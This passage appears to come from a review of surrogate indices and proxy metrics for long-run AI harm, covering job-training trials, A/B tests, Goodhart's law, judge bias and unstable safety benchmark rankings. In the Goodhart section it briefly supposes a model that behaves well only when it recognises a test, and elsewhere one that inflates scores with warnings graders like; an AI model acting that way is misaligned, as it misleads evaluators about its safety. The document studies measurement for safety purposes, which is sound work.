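The best-known test of the method uses data from GAIN, a job-training programme that California introduced in the 1980s to help people on welfare find work. In a randomised trial in Riverside, 4,405 people took part in the programme and 1,040 formed a control group. Over the following nine years (36 quarters), the programme raised the average quarterly employment rate by 6.4 percentage points.

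Athey and colleagues tested whether they could have found this sooner. They set aside Riverside's long-run outcomes and built the index from 13,725 people in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego, ignoring who had been in the programme there. The early measurements were employment, earnings and welfare payments. They compared the index with a simpler method, which assumes the average effect so far will continue.

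| Quarters of early data | Early effect carried forward | Surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.049 | 0.011 |
| 2 | 0.087 | 0.033 |
| 3 | 0.104 | 0.042 |
| 6 | 0.117 | 0.061 |
| 12 | 0.108 | 0.065 |
| **True long-run effect** | 0.064 | 0.064 |

After six quarters the index was almost exactly right, while the simpler method gave nearly twice the true effect. The programme's effect was large at first and then faded. The index allowed for this because the old data showed how much of early employment usually lasts.

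For the first two quarters, though, the simpler method came closer. The index's first estimate of 0.011 was also misleadingly precise, with a standard error of only 0.003. That standard error covered only sampling uncertainty and left out the much larger error from a failed assumption. Sigerson and colleagues report that participants in the platform workshop warned about the same problem. Someone with only one quarter of data could have concluded, with apparent confidence, that the programme did very little.

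Because the long-run outcomes were known, the researchers could also test the assumptions. After one quarter, people in the programme did better than others with the same early record by 0.052. After six quarters the gap was 0.004, which is consistent with surrogacy. Comparability still failed after six quarters, with a gap of 0.011 between Riverside and the other places. The index may still have worked because a gap that is the same for everyone cancels out.

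Nobody could have run these tests at the time. With six quarters of data and no assumption of surrogacy, the bounds on the employment effect run from −0.186 to 0.124. If we assume surrogacy but not comparability, they run from −0.076 to 0.194. Both ranges include zero, so neither shows whether the programme helped or hurt, even though the index was accurate to within half a percentage point.

### The record in other trials

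Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023), in *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, ran the same kind of test on nine randomised trials in poorer countries. The trials covered cash grants, deworming, psychotherapy and other programmes, and measured outcomes 5 to 20 years after treatment. Bernard, Lee and Wang built the index from each trial's own control group, which should make comparability easier to satisfy.

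The index still underestimated the long-run effects. The average true effect was 0.105 standard deviations, and the index's average error was between −0.05 and −0.07, depending on the statistical method, so its estimates averaged roughly half the true effect. Its standard errors were about half the size of those from the actual long-run results, which again made the estimates look more precise than they were.

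In a simple regression, using many early measurements instead of the single best one reduced the average error only slightly, from −0.059 to −0.049. Adding background information generally made the results worse. Bernard and colleagues think the main problems were missing surrogates and errors in the prediction formula, and that adding background information may have removed another error that had partly offset these two.

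They suggest treating the index as a reasonable lower bound on a programme's benefit. This helps a charity avoid overstating what it achieves, but it is less useful to a safety team, because an index that underestimates a benefit by half might also underestimate a harm by half.

The index can also overestimate effects. According to *Estimating the Long-Term Effects of Novel Treatments* (2021), this happens when good early results in the old data led to further investment in the same people. The prediction formula then counts gains from the later investment as effects of the early results.

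The results at Netflix look much better. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) used the first 14 days of data to predict average outcomes over 63 days for 1,098 versions of the company's personalisation algorithms. The index led to the same statistical conclusion as the full 63 days of data about 95% of the time.

That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because a rule that always predicted "no statistically significant effect" would have matched about 79% of the 63-day results. The results for launch decisions are more informative. The index identified 65% of the changes worth launching, meaning those with a significant positive effect after 63 days. Of the changes that would have been launched based on the index, 79% had a significant positive effect in the full data, and none had a significant negative one.

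*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) estimated effects on 18-month revenue from subscribers to the *Boston Globe*. The surrogate index also succeeded here: after the first month, its estimates were indistinguishable from those based on actual revenue.

Estimates of long-run effects can be wrong even when they use commercial data. Sigerson and colleagues describe a 21-month experiment at the music service Pandora that randomly varied the amount of advertising. Researchers compared its results with estimates from several methods that did not use the random assignment. Those estimates were often biased and sometimes got the direction of the effect wrong.

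### Do AI harms resemble the successful cases?

The most accurate forecasts predicted an outcome from earlier values of the same outcome. At Netflix, the 14 days of early data were part of the 63-day average that the index predicted. In Riverside, early employment predicted later employment, and the first six quarters made up a sixth of the final average. A safety flag, by contrast, is not an early value of the harm it is used to predict.

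The method could suit some AI harms better if companies measured people directly. A company could give users the same loneliness questionnaire after two weeks, three months and a year, and build an index from the early answers. This approach might also suit dependence and loss of skill, because they probably develop gradually in many users. It would work less well for a suicide attempt or a ruinous investment, which may have no earlier version to measure. Such events are also rare, so even a large old dataset would contain few.

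The successful cases also involved familiar kinds of change. Netflix was testing one personalisation algorithm after another, and its researchers built the index from the same users' earlier behaviour or from a similar test. According to Sigerson and colleagues, participants in the platform workshop generally agreed that an index works well only within one class of experiment, so an index learned from changes to notifications could be very misleading about changes to ranking. A chatbot update that changes only its tone might count as the same class. If the update lets the chatbot remember past conversations or spend the user's money, the old data may be little help in predicting its long-run effects.

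Permanent changes raise another problem. A user of B keeps using B after the two-week test ends, so B can go on affecting them in ways that the early measurements could not have picked up. The Netflix forecasts for day 63 held up even though the algorithms stayed in place after day 14, but a year leaves much more time for new effects. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* offers a method for this case that lets the forecast depend on the treatment itself as well as on early measurements and users' characteristics. The method outperformed existing ones in two experiments on the social network WeChat, each with more than a million users.

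### Methods with weaker assumptions

Several recent methods try to correct for a hidden common cause, such as a personal crisis that leads to both flags and harm. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (Hung and Chen, 2026) uses two imperfect proxies to adjust for a cause that nobody measured directly. The first must be something that neither the treatment nor the early outcomes affect, such as a wellbeing questionnaire from before the experiment. The second can be a later survey, provided the answers do not themselves affect the long-run outcome.

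In data from Job Corps, a US training programme, this method gave estimates close to the experimental results in cases where the standard index was biased. It still assumes that the treatment affects the long-run outcome only through the early measurements. Hung and Chen explain that any other effect is impossible to estimate when no dataset contains both the treatment and the long-run outcome.

Bibaut and colleagues use past experiments instead. If earlier experiments randomly increased some people's hours of use, researchers can measure the resulting change in later harm. Free time cannot explain the change, because random assignment made average free time equal in both groups. This works only if the company kept records of which version people used and what happened to them in the long run. With further assumptions, the method can also account for some effects that bypass the main surrogates.

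In *Many Hands Make Light Work*, Hartog, Lei and colleagues (2026) treat each past experiment as a single data point instead of predicting individual outcomes. They learn how effects in the first 20 days relate to the effect on day 55. For a new experiment, they use only past experiments with similar early effects. In data from 196 experiments at the delivery company DoorDash, they found signs that both surrogacy and comparability fail, and their method did better than the alternatives they tested.

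This is a form of trial-level surrogacy, and it needs many past experiments. A regression on 20 days of early effects requires at least 20 experiments and usually many more. DoorDash has plenty, but an AI company that releases a few major models a year does not, unless smaller updates are similar enough to count.

Another option is to accept a range instead of a single estimate. *A Sensitivity Analysis of the Surrogate Index Approach* (Fan, Manzanares and colleagues, 2026) drops the surrogacy assumption but keeps comparability. It shows that we can then calculate the effect if we know the copula of treatment and outcome among people with the same early measurements and background. If we don't know the copula, we get a range of possible effects.

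### Language models in place of users

Some organisations want to speed up experiments further by using a language model to simulate users. The model receives a description of a person, responds to version A or B, and produces a simulated outcome. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren, 2026) treats this simulated outcome as a surrogate for what a real person would do.

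The simulation doesn't have to imitate people perfectly, because researchers can use an experiment with real people to learn how simulated outcomes relate to human ones, then correct later simulations accordingly. This again requires surrogacy and comparability. Surrogacy here means that once we know the simulated outcome and the person's background, knowing the version doesn't improve the forecast of the human outcome, and comparability means that the relationship between simulated and human outcomes stays the same in the new simulation.

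Persson and colleagues tested the approach on the Upworthy Research Archive, a collection of headline experiments with real readers. The raw simulations recovered only 39% of the effect on humans, and a flexible correction recovered the rest.

Randomness in the model's answers adds further error, because a single answer may differ greatly from its typical response. Unlike most sources of error here, this one is easy to fix, by averaging many answers. In a simulation with deliberately noisy answers and a true effect of 0.30, using one answer per person gave an estimate of about 0.02, while averaging 200 answers per person gave about 0.28.

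If human results exist for earlier versions, researchers can partly test surrogacy by checking whether the corrected simulation gets the average human outcome right for each version separately. A failure shows that surrogacy is false for those versions, but a pass doesn't show that it will hold for a new one.

Persson and colleagues also bound the error that arises when the simulated sample differs from the human one. If the two distributions differ by 10% for each version and the outcome is yes/no, the estimated effect could be off by up to 20 percentage points. (Their general formula gives 40 points because it also covers outcomes that can be negative.) An error that large would make the estimate useless for a harm that affects 8% of users.

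Using simulated users to predict harm after a year would take two steps. The first would predict real people's early outcomes from the simulation, and the second would predict later harm from those outcomes. Each step needs its own surrogacy and comparability assumptions, and the errors can compound. If an uncorrected simulation captured 39% of an early effect, and a surrogate index then captured half of the long-run effect, the final estimate would be about a fifth of the true effect.

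The company could skip the middle step by correcting the simulation against harm measured after a year. But that would require an experiment that had followed real people for a year, and no such experiment exists yet for a new model.

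## Why a proxy that works on average can still rank models wrongly

Suppose a regulator wants to rank ten chatbots by long-run harm. Each model has one average score and one average level of harm. Let r be the correlation across models between score and safety, where safety is harm with the sign reversed. Even when r is high, the score can put many pairs of models in the wrong order.

### How often the order is wrong

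Assume that score and safety are jointly normal across models. This means that both follow bell curves, that average safety rises in a straight line with the score, and that models scatter equally widely around that line at every score. If we pick two models at random, the chance that the safer one has the lower score is

arccos(r) / π

We can show this by taking the differences between the two models in score and in safety, and dividing each by its standard deviation. These differences are also jointly normal with correlation r, so we can write the score difference as X and the safety difference as rX + √(1 − r²) Z, where X and Z are independent standard normal variables. On a graph of X against Z, the point for a random pair of models is equally likely to lie in any direction from the centre. One line through the centre separates pairs by which model has the higher score, and another separates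 them by which model is safer. The score ranks the models wrongly in two opposite wedges between these lines, each with an angle of arccos(r). Together they take up 2 arccos(r) of the circle's 2π radians, so the probability of a wrong ranking is arccos(r)/π.

| Correlation between score and safety | Chance of ranking two models wrongly | Wrong pairs expected among ten models (out of 45) |
|---|---|---|
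| 0.99 | 4.5% | 2 |
| 0.9 | 14% | 6.5 |
| 0.7 | 25% | 11 |
| 0.5 | 33% | 15 |
| 0 | 50% | 22.5 |

A safety test that correlated with long-run harm at 0.9 would be remarkably good, but it would still rank about one in seven pairs of models in the wrong order.

The formula assumes that both models come from the population used to measure r. It also assumes a Gaussian copula, the form of dependence found in a joint normal distribution. Other forms of dependence can produce the same correlation but a different error rate.

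### Similar candidates

Few real choices are between two random models. A buyer compares a handful of leading models, and a company compares several versions of its next release. Such candidates often have similar scores. If the standard deviation of their scores is a fraction u of the standard deviation in the wider population, the correlation among them is

r′ = ur / √(1 − r² + u²r²)

With r = 0.9, the score accounts for 0.81 of the variance in safety, and the other 0.19 comes from things the score misses. Shrinking the spread of scores to 30% of its former width multiplies the first part by 0.09, which leaves 0.073. The second part stays at 0.19. The correlation is now √(0.073 / 0.263) ≈ 0.53, so the score ranks about 32% of pairs wrongly instead of 14%. (The 32% assumes that the candidates' scores still follow a bell curve.)

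Keeping only the top 1% of scorers has almost the same effect, because it cuts the spread of scores to 31% of its original value. Schultzberg connects a similar problem to the more general Pearson–Lawley selection formulas. A company's records may cover only changes that passed an earlier screen, and the relationship among those changes differs from the one among all changes.

The formula also assumes that the candidates differ as much as models in general do in the things the score doesn't measure. This is doubtful for two versions of the same model, which probably share many of those things, so the correlation may fall by less than the formula predicts. The assumption is more reasonable for leading models from different companies.

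### Choosing the top scorer

Suppose a model's score is its true safety plus an unrelated error. The top scorer is probably a safe model, but its error probably also raised its score. If safety and error are both normally distributed, the model's expected lead over the average model in true safety is r² times its lead in score, where r is the correlation between score and true safety. A 10-point lead in score therefore corresponds to an expected lead in safety of about 8 points if r = 0.9, 5 if r = 0.7 and 2.5 if r = 0.5.

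Part of the error comes from which prompts the testers happened to use, and testing again with new prompts reduces that part. It doesn't reduce error that recurs in every test, such as the inflated score a model gets by habitually adding warnings that graders like but users ignore.

In this example, the top scorer is still the best choice because a higher score always means higher expected safety, but selection can fail more badly. This problem is usually called Goodhart's law, best known in the words of the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, use the same model, in which a score is the goal plus an independent error, and study what happens to the goal as selection on the score becomes ever stricter. They show that the outcome depends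 heavily on how common extreme errors are. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that the error is independent of the goal.

In the table, a power law is a distribution in which extreme values are rare but far more common than under a bell curve.

| True safety | Error in the score | Effect of ever stricter selection |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | Safety keeps rising |
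| Between fixed limits | Exponential | Safety rises, then stops rising |
| Between fixed limits | Power law | Safety rises, then falls back to the average |
| Power law | Power law with fewer extreme values | The score becomes an almost perfect guide |
| Exponential | Power law, with the largest errors in the least safe models | Safety falls to its minimum |

In the first row, the correlation between score and safety among the remaining models falls to zero, but very slowly. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this "benign" because selection still works. They show that the result also holds when error and safety are related, as long as safety varies more than error.

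In the third row, the proxy fails at very high scores because safety can contribute only so much to a score. The rest must be error, so a top score is weak evidence about safety. In the last row, the models with the largest errors score highest, and they are also the least safe. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test would fit this pattern.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rough rule from the power-law case for how selective to be. With a correlation of 0.9, choosing from a group much smaller than the top half could be counterproductive, and choosing safely from the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. These figures deserve some scepticism because the underlying theorem applies when errors are very small compared with the differences in the goal, and they are not that small at a correlation of 0.9.

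Most safety scores are pass rates, which cannot go above 100%, but their errors can still be extreme because harm can be extreme. If a few models do enormous harm and still score about as well as the rest, the scores' errors for those models are enormous too. El-Mhamdi and Hoang make this point and add that their theorems do not cover this case, since the error then depends on the goal.

They also simulate a case that resembles slow harm from a chatbot. An algorithm recommends content to a user for 100 rounds and adjusts to the user's feedback. The more the user consumes, the more their stated wishes drift towards what they have already seen. The test measures the user's satisfaction correctly except that it underestimates this drift. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the test result correlated at 0.8 with true satisfaction. The best version achieved a true satisfaction of 56,539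 on the paper's scale, but the version with the best test result achieved only 986. The simulation is deliberately simple and shows only that such a failure is possible when the correlation is high.

### Training on the score

Training a model to score well is a much more thorough search than picking one of ten finished models. Training favours any change that raises the score, whether or not that change reduces harm.

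A theorem that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell published in 2020 describes what happens when a developer raises a proxy as far as possible. It treats the world as a list of features, such as the accuracy of a chatbot's replies and the time its users spend with friends. The proxy depends on only some of these features, and improving any feature uses up part of a limited budget. When the proxy reaches its maximum, every feature it leaves out is at its lowest possible level, because otherwise the developer could take resources from that feature and raise the proxy further.

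In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth examines when this result is bad. In one example, two features, x and y, are equally valuable, so true value is x + y. Neither can be negative, and the budget is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. The best choice is about 3.3 of each, for a total of 6.6. Maximising a proxy that measures only x gives x = 4.25 and y = 0, for a total of about 4.25.

Whether this is a loss depends on the starting point. Someone who began with 3 of each drops from 6 to 4.25, but someone who began with 2 of each rises from 4 to 4.25, and so ends up slightly better off by maximising an incomplete proxy.

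Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell gave a condition under which maximising a proxy eventually does harm, but Neth objects that it guarantees harm only if the neglected features can fall far enough. It also excludes any case in which there is a limit to how bad things can get. Neth proposes two other conditions:

- If every best possible outcome has at least some of a feature that the proxy leaves out, then maximising the proxy misses the best outcome.
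- If some neglected feature is above its minimum today, and every outcome with that feature at its minimum is worse than today, then maximising the proxy eventually makes things worse than they are now.

The second condition is plausible for chatbots. Most users now have some life away from the screen, and it is hard to imagine replies good enough to make up for losing all of it. But these results describe the end of the process and do not show how soon the damage begins. A modest effort to improve a score may do only good. The proxy and the true value can also reach their maximum together, for example when the neglected feature adds less value per unit of resources than the measured one.

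Neth suggests stopping as soon as things get worse, which requires only a rough sense of the direction of change. This could work for a policy whose effects appear within weeks, but if the harm takes a year to appear, a developer would stop about a year too late.

### Judges that are less accurate for one model

Many safety tests use a language model to judge each reply. Schultzberg shows that if the judge does better than chance and is equally accurate for the two models being compared, its mistakes shrink the measured difference between them but don't reverse it.

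The problem arises when accuracy differs between models. Let Se be the share of good replies that the judge passes and Sp the share of bad replies that it fails, with a subscript for the model, and let p_B be the share of B's replies that are really good. Then

observed gain = (Se_A + Sp_A − 1) × true gain + (Se_B − Se_A) × p_B − (Sp_B − Sp_A) × (1 − p_B)

In Schultzberg's example, 63% of A's replies and 65% of B's are good, so B is 2.0 points better. The judge fails 95% of bad replies from either model. It passes 90% of good replies from A but only 87% of those from B, perhaps because B writes in an unfamiliar style. The first term is 0.85 × 2.0 = 1.7 points and the second is −3 × 0.65 = −1.95 points, so B's pass rate is 0.25 points lower than A's. The order would have been reversed by any gap above 2.6 points between the judge's pass rates for good replies from A and from B.

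More test cases would not help, because they reduce only random error. With 1,000 independent replies from each model, the margin of error is about 4 points, and the test ranks the pair wrongly about 55% of the time. With a million replies, the margin is 0.14 points and the test is almost certain to rank the pair wrongly.

The same thing could happen in the running example, where B cuts the share of users with an unsafe reply from 10% to 5%. Suppose the company replaces its reviewers with this judge. B's measured advantage disappears if the share of safe conversations the judge wrongly flags is about 4.5 percentage points higher under B than under A.

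One known cause of unequal accuracy is that language models favour their own writing when they act as judges. People can check for unequal accuracy by grading a sample of replies from both models and measuring the judge's accuracy on each model separately, since a single figure for all models would hide the difference.

### Rankings that change with the test set-up

Testers have to choose how to word the prompts, how much randomness to allow in the replies and how to grade them. Several studies in 2026 measured how much these choices affect safety rankings.

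In *SafetyRepro*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) tested three small open-weight models on five benchmarks. They varied the prompt template, the randomness of the replies, the number of worked examples in the prompt and the scoring method, which gave 48 set-ups for four of the benchmarks and 12 for the fifth. For each pair of models, they counted how many set-ups reversed the more common ranking. The figures below are for the least stable pair on each benchmark.

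| Benchmark | What it tests | Set-ups with the less common order | Orders of the three models found, out of six |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Repeating popular falsehoods | 48% | 5 |
| BBQ | Social bias | 44% | 4 |
| ToxiGen | Implicit hate speech | 35% | 5 |
| XSTest | Refusing harmless requests | 29% | 6 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Social bias | 25% | 3 |

On TruthfulQA, at least 23 of the 48 set-ups must have put that pair in the wrong order, whichever model is really more truthful.

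Part of the instability comes from mixing two scoring methods that measure somewhat different things. One scores an answer that the model writes out, and the other compares the probabilities that the model assigns to fixed answers. When Li and colleagues considered only the set-ups with written answers, the TruthfulQA figure fell to 36% and the BBQ figure to 25%. All 12 TruthfulQA set-ups that compared probabilities gave the same ranking. The three models are also similar in size and much less capable than the leading models, so the results may not apply to more capable models or to models that differ more from each other.

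Changing only the judge's instructions can change a ranking. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, collected replies from six models to the 400 harmful requests in the HarmBench benchmark. One language model then judged the same replies under 12 sets of instructions that all used the same definition of harm. The share of DeepSeek V3's replies that it judged harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Rewording instructions without changing their structure moved that share by up to 20 percentage points.

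The rankings changed less than the rates, because stricter instructions raised the harmful share for most models at once. Agreement between two rankings, measured by Kendall's tau, averaged 0.89, so switching from one set of instructions to another reversed the order of about one pair of models in eighteen. Most reversals were between models with similar rates. When Zhang resampled the 400 requests, the order of GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 depended on the instructions in 84% of the resamples.

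DeepSeek V3 had the highest rate every time. The order of MiniMax M2 and GPT-4.1 differed between instructions in about half of the resamples, so Zhang overstates the result by also calling MiniMax M2's place as the safest model stable.

In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) paired the prompts from each of five benchmarks with the scoring method from each, giving 25 combinations, and tested 13 open models. The scoring methods differed greatly in strictness. For one set of prompts, about 97% of replies counted as unsafe under the original method, but only 12% of the same replies did under another.

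When the method that flagged nearly everything was excluded, some models near the top and bottom of the ranking barely moved. Gemma-2, one of the safest, always ranked between 11th and 13th, where 13th is safest. The middle was much less stable, and one model adapted for finance moved across nine positions. We would expect this from the formula for similar candidates.

Agreement also depended on the type of harm. For fraud, the average rank correlation between benchmarks was 0.84, but for privacy it was only 0.29. If the rankings followed the normal model above, two benchmarks would disagree about 17% of pairs on fraud and about 40% on privacy. Whenever two tests order a pair differently, one of them must be wrong. The error rates of two privacy benchmarks would therefore add up to at least 40%, so at least one of them would rank 20% of pairs or more wrongly. (Agreement would prove much less,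 since two tests can make the same mistake.)

Leading models also change rank when the answer format changes. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested five models on the same 70 questions about sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The models answered once by multiple choice and once in their own words.

| Model | Non-sycophantic answers, multiple choice | Non-sycophantic answers, own words |
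|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 57% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 42% | 75% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 32% | 49% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 22% | 54% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 15% | 29% |

Two of the ten pairs change order, including the pair at the top. A program scored one format by reading off the chosen letter, while a language model graded the answers in the other. Either the format or the scoring method could have caused the change.

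In the main experiment, with 60,112 graded responses from six models, Gringras compared asking questions directly with asking them through three kinds of scaffold, the software that developers build around a model to handle complex tasks. One scaffold splits a question into parts and combines the answers. On the same sycophancy questions, it lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Testing the two models without the scaffold would be a poor guide to which is more sycophantic with it.

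Gringras also estimated how well a model's overall safety score would carry over to other scaffolds and benchmarks, on a scale from 0 to 1. The estimate was 0.25, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 0.88. The calculation used only five models, so it cannot show whether an overall score is nearly useless or very good.

### What a claim about two models needs

A correlation describes a whole population of models. Someone who says that B is safer than A also needs to know how far apart the two scores are. Under the normal model, if B leads by d standard deviations of the scores in that population, the chance that A is really safer is

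Φ(−rd / √(2(1 − r²)))

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value.

| Correlation | Chance of a wrong order with a lead of 1 standard deviation | Lead needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7% | 1.1 standard deviations |
| 0.7 | 24% | 2.4 |
| 0.5 | 34% | 4.0 |

The highest and lowest of ten random scores are typically about 3.1 standard deviations apart. At a correlation of 0.5, that gap is usually too small to rank even the top and bottom models with 95% confidence. In the running example, B's average score is 5 points higher than A's. If scores across models have a standard deviation of 5 points, that lead is enough for 95% confidence only when the correlation is above about 0.92.

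These figures treat the errors for A and B as random draws from the same distribution. The company would also need evidence for that. It could check the judge's accuracy on each model, confirm that neither model was trained on the test or similar material, and see whether B still leads under other reasonable set-ups.

It also needs a reliable estimate of r, which requires following the users of several models for long enough to measure the harm. Suppose a company did this for ten models and found a correlation of 0.9. The 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.62 to 0.98, so the chance of ranking two random models wrongly could be anywhere from 7% to 29%.

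## Learning from past releases whether score changes predict outcome changes

A company that has replaced its model many times could compare the change in safety score with the change in long-run harm for each past release, if it had measured both. If larger gains in score reliably came with larger falls in harm, the company could use the next gain in score to forecast the next fall in harm. Medical statisticians call this relationship trial-level surrogacy, because each clinical trial supplies one pair of effects, one on the surrogate and one on the outcome.

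### Patients and trials

Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues (2000), in *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments*, proposed judging a surrogate by two numbers. The individual-level R² shows how closely the surrogate and the outcome go together among patients in the same trial on the same treatment. The trial-level R² shows how closely a treatment's effects on the two go together across trials. Write ΔS for a trial's effect on the surrogate and ΔY for its effect on the outcome, where a higher Y is better (the opposite of H). In its simplest form,

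R² = Cov(ΔS, ΔY)² / (Var(ΔS) × Var(ΔY))

If the trial-level R² is 1, the effect on the surrogate (ΔS) predicts the effect on the outcome (ΔY) exactly. If it is 0.6, 40% of the variance in ΔY remains after we know ΔS. We can't estimate R² from one trial, because one trial gives the ratio of the two effects but not how much that ratio varies between trials.

The paper's main example covers four trials of chemotherapy for ovarian cancer, with time until the cancer progressed as the surrogate for survival. Four trials were too few, so the researchers treated each hospital in the two larger trials as a separate unit, which gave them 50 units. The trial-level R² was 0.94 and the individual-level R² was 0.89. The second example is a drug trial for an eye disease, with vision after six months as the surrogate for vision after a year. The trial-level R² was only 0.69 and the individual-level R² only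 0.48, which the researchers judged too low, even though the surrogate was an earlier measurement of the outcome itself.

A surrogate can do well at one level and fail at the other. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) compares two surrogates used in breast cancer.

| Surrogate | Final outcome | Trials | Link between patients | Trial-level R² (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
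| No cancer left at surgery, after drug treatment | Time without relapse or death | 12 | 56% lower rate of relapse or death | 0.03 (0 to 0.25) |
| Time without disease after surgery | Survival | 8 | Correlation of 0.90 | 0.85 (0.67 to 1.00) |

Patients with no cancer left at surgery did far better than other patients. But treatments that left more patients cancer-free at surgery did not predictably delay relapse or death.

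Direct effects and common causes, the familiar sources of the surrogate paradox, can both produce this pattern. Buyse and colleagues consider a third explanation most important: doctors act on the surrogate. If they give stronger drugs to patients who still have cancer at surgery, a treatment that leaves more such patients may end up with the same survival as one that leaves fewer. An AI company might do something similar by adding safeguards to a model that scored badly. The model would then cause less harm than its score predicted, and the record would make the score look less useful than it was.

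### The chance of a paradox in the next trial

Researchers can also use data from many trials to estimate directly how often the surrogate will improve while the outcome worsens. In *Surrogacy marker paradox measures in meta-analytic settings*, Elliott and colleagues assume that ΔS and ΔY are jointly normal across trials and calculate the probability that the next trial will have a positive ΔS and a negative ΔY.

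Shafie Khorassani and colleagues point out that this probability depends on the average effects as well as on the correlation. Consider an invented chatbot that answers customer-support questions, which Schultzberg uses as a running example. The score is the percentage of replies that a test judges correct. The outcome is the percentage of customers whose problem is solved without a human taking over or the customer coming back within seven days. Across past changes to the chatbot, the true effects are:

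| | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on the score | +0.5 points | 2 points |
| Effect on the outcome | +0.05 points | 0.3 points |

With a trial-level R² of 0.6, the chance that a new change improves the score and worsens the outcome is about 12%. About 60% of changes improve the score, so roughly one in five of those worsens the outcome for customers. If the average change improved the outcome by 0.6 points, the chance of a better score with a worse outcome would be below 2.3% however weak the correlation, because very few changes would worsen the outcome at all.

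A developer who has measured a gain in score will want to know whether it is large enough to predict a better outcome. Burzykowski and Buyse defined the "surrogate threshold effect" as the smallest effect on the surrogate that predicts a benefit with a chosen level of confidence. Elliott and colleagues' method includes a similar threshold, which Shafie Khorassani and colleagues tried to estimate from a glaucoma trial with 14 centres and a blood-pressure trial with 62. The risk of a paradox appeared low in both trials, but the estimated threshold was too unstable to use.

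### Two kinds of surrogacy that can come apart completely

Schultzberg applies trial-level surrogacy to products built on language models, treating each product change as a trial. According to Proposition 1 of the paper, surrogacy can hold within each change without holding across changes, and vice versa.

The first half of the proof uses an example in which every change raises scores by 1 or 2 points, and an independent coin flip decides whether the outcome improves or worsens by 1 point. Within any one change, the entire effect on the outcome happens through the score. If scores rise by 2, for example, each point of score improves or worsens the outcome by half a point, depending on the coin flip. Once we know a user's score, learning which version they used tells us nothing more about their outcome, so Prentice's surrogacy criterion holds. But the link between score and outcome differs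 from change to change, so comparability fails, and a company that sees a gain of 2 points faces even odds of benefit and harm.

In the second half, every change has the same effect on the score as on the outcome, so the score predicts the outcome's direction perfectly. But each user's score also contains random noise, so you can't tell exactly from it how much the change helped that user. Knowing which version they used therefore still improves the forecast of their outcome, and Prentice's criterion fails.

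A company can therefore use a score without showing that its changes to a model affect harm through whatever the score measures. But it must assume that the next change comes from the same population as the past ones, which Schultzberg calls the strongest assumption in the paper.

### How noise hides a strong relationship

A launch log, a company's record of past changes, contains only estimates of effects, because each test uses a limited number of prompts and each experiment with users includes a limited number of people. In the support example, the standard error is 1 point for the score and 0.3 points for the outcome.

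| | Variance of true effects | Variance added by noise | Variance in the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Outcome | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.18 |

True differences account for 80% of the variance in the measured score effects and 50% of the variance in the measured outcome effects. If the errors in the two measurements are unrelated, the noise does not change the covariance, so a true R² of 0.6 appears in the log as 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24. A company could easily dismiss a useful test because of this low figure.

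Subtracting the known noise from each variance before calculating R² corrects this. In this example, the variances become 5 − 1 = 4 and 0.18 − 0.09 = 0.09, which brings the R² back to 0.6. Schultzberg checked the correction in simulations with 200 past changes, a true R² of 0.5 and as much noise as real variation. The estimates averaged 0.13 without the correction and 0.53 with it, although a typical corrected estimate was still off by about 0.17.

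Noise can also make a surrogate look better than it is. If the company computes the score and the outcome from the same conversations, an unusual batch of users will shift both. With a correlation of 0.5 between the errors, the corrected estimate in the support example rises from about 0.6 to 0.98. *Bias in Meta-Analytic Modeling of Surrogate Endpoints in Cancer Screening Trials* (2025) finds that uncertainty in each trial's estimates can bias results in the surrogate's favour. This may be partly because each trial measures both endpoints in the same patients.

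The ovarian cancer result could have the same weakness. Some of the 50 units had as few as two patients, and most patients died within a year of progression, so chance differences between patients would have moved both estimated effects in the same direction. A model that separates variation between patients from variation between units gave a similar R² of 0.95, but its standard error was 0.098, almost six times as large.

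### A rule for releasing, testing or abandoning a change

Schultzberg turns the corrected figures into a decision rule with three results:

- Release the change without an experiment if the chance that it fails to improve the outcome is at most 10%.
- Abandon it if the chance that it improves the outcome is at most 10%.
- Otherwise run an A/B test, which randomly assigns real users to the old or new version.

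If true effects and noise are normally distributed, the chances follow from a straight line. For a measured score gain of x points in the support example,

predicted effect on the outcome = 0.05 + 0.093 × (x − 0.5)

The slope is the covariance of the true effects, 0.465, divided by the variance of the measured score effects, 5. Actual effects scatter around the prediction with a standard deviation of 0.216. At x = 2.94, the predicted gain is 0.277 points, or 1.28 standard deviations above zero, so a normally distributed effect has a 10% chance of being negative. The company can therefore release any change that scores at least 2.94 points better than the current version. By the same calculation, it should abandon any change that scores at least 3.02 points worse.

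The rule releases 14% of changes and abandons 6%. The other 80% still need an experiment. A stronger relationship helps, but less than one might expect:

| Trial-level R² | Gain needed for release | Released | Abandoned | Sent to an A/B test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4.84 points | 3% | 0.4% | 97% |
| 0.6 | 2.94 points | 14% | 6% | 80% |
| 0.9 | 1.85 points | 27% | 16% | 57% |

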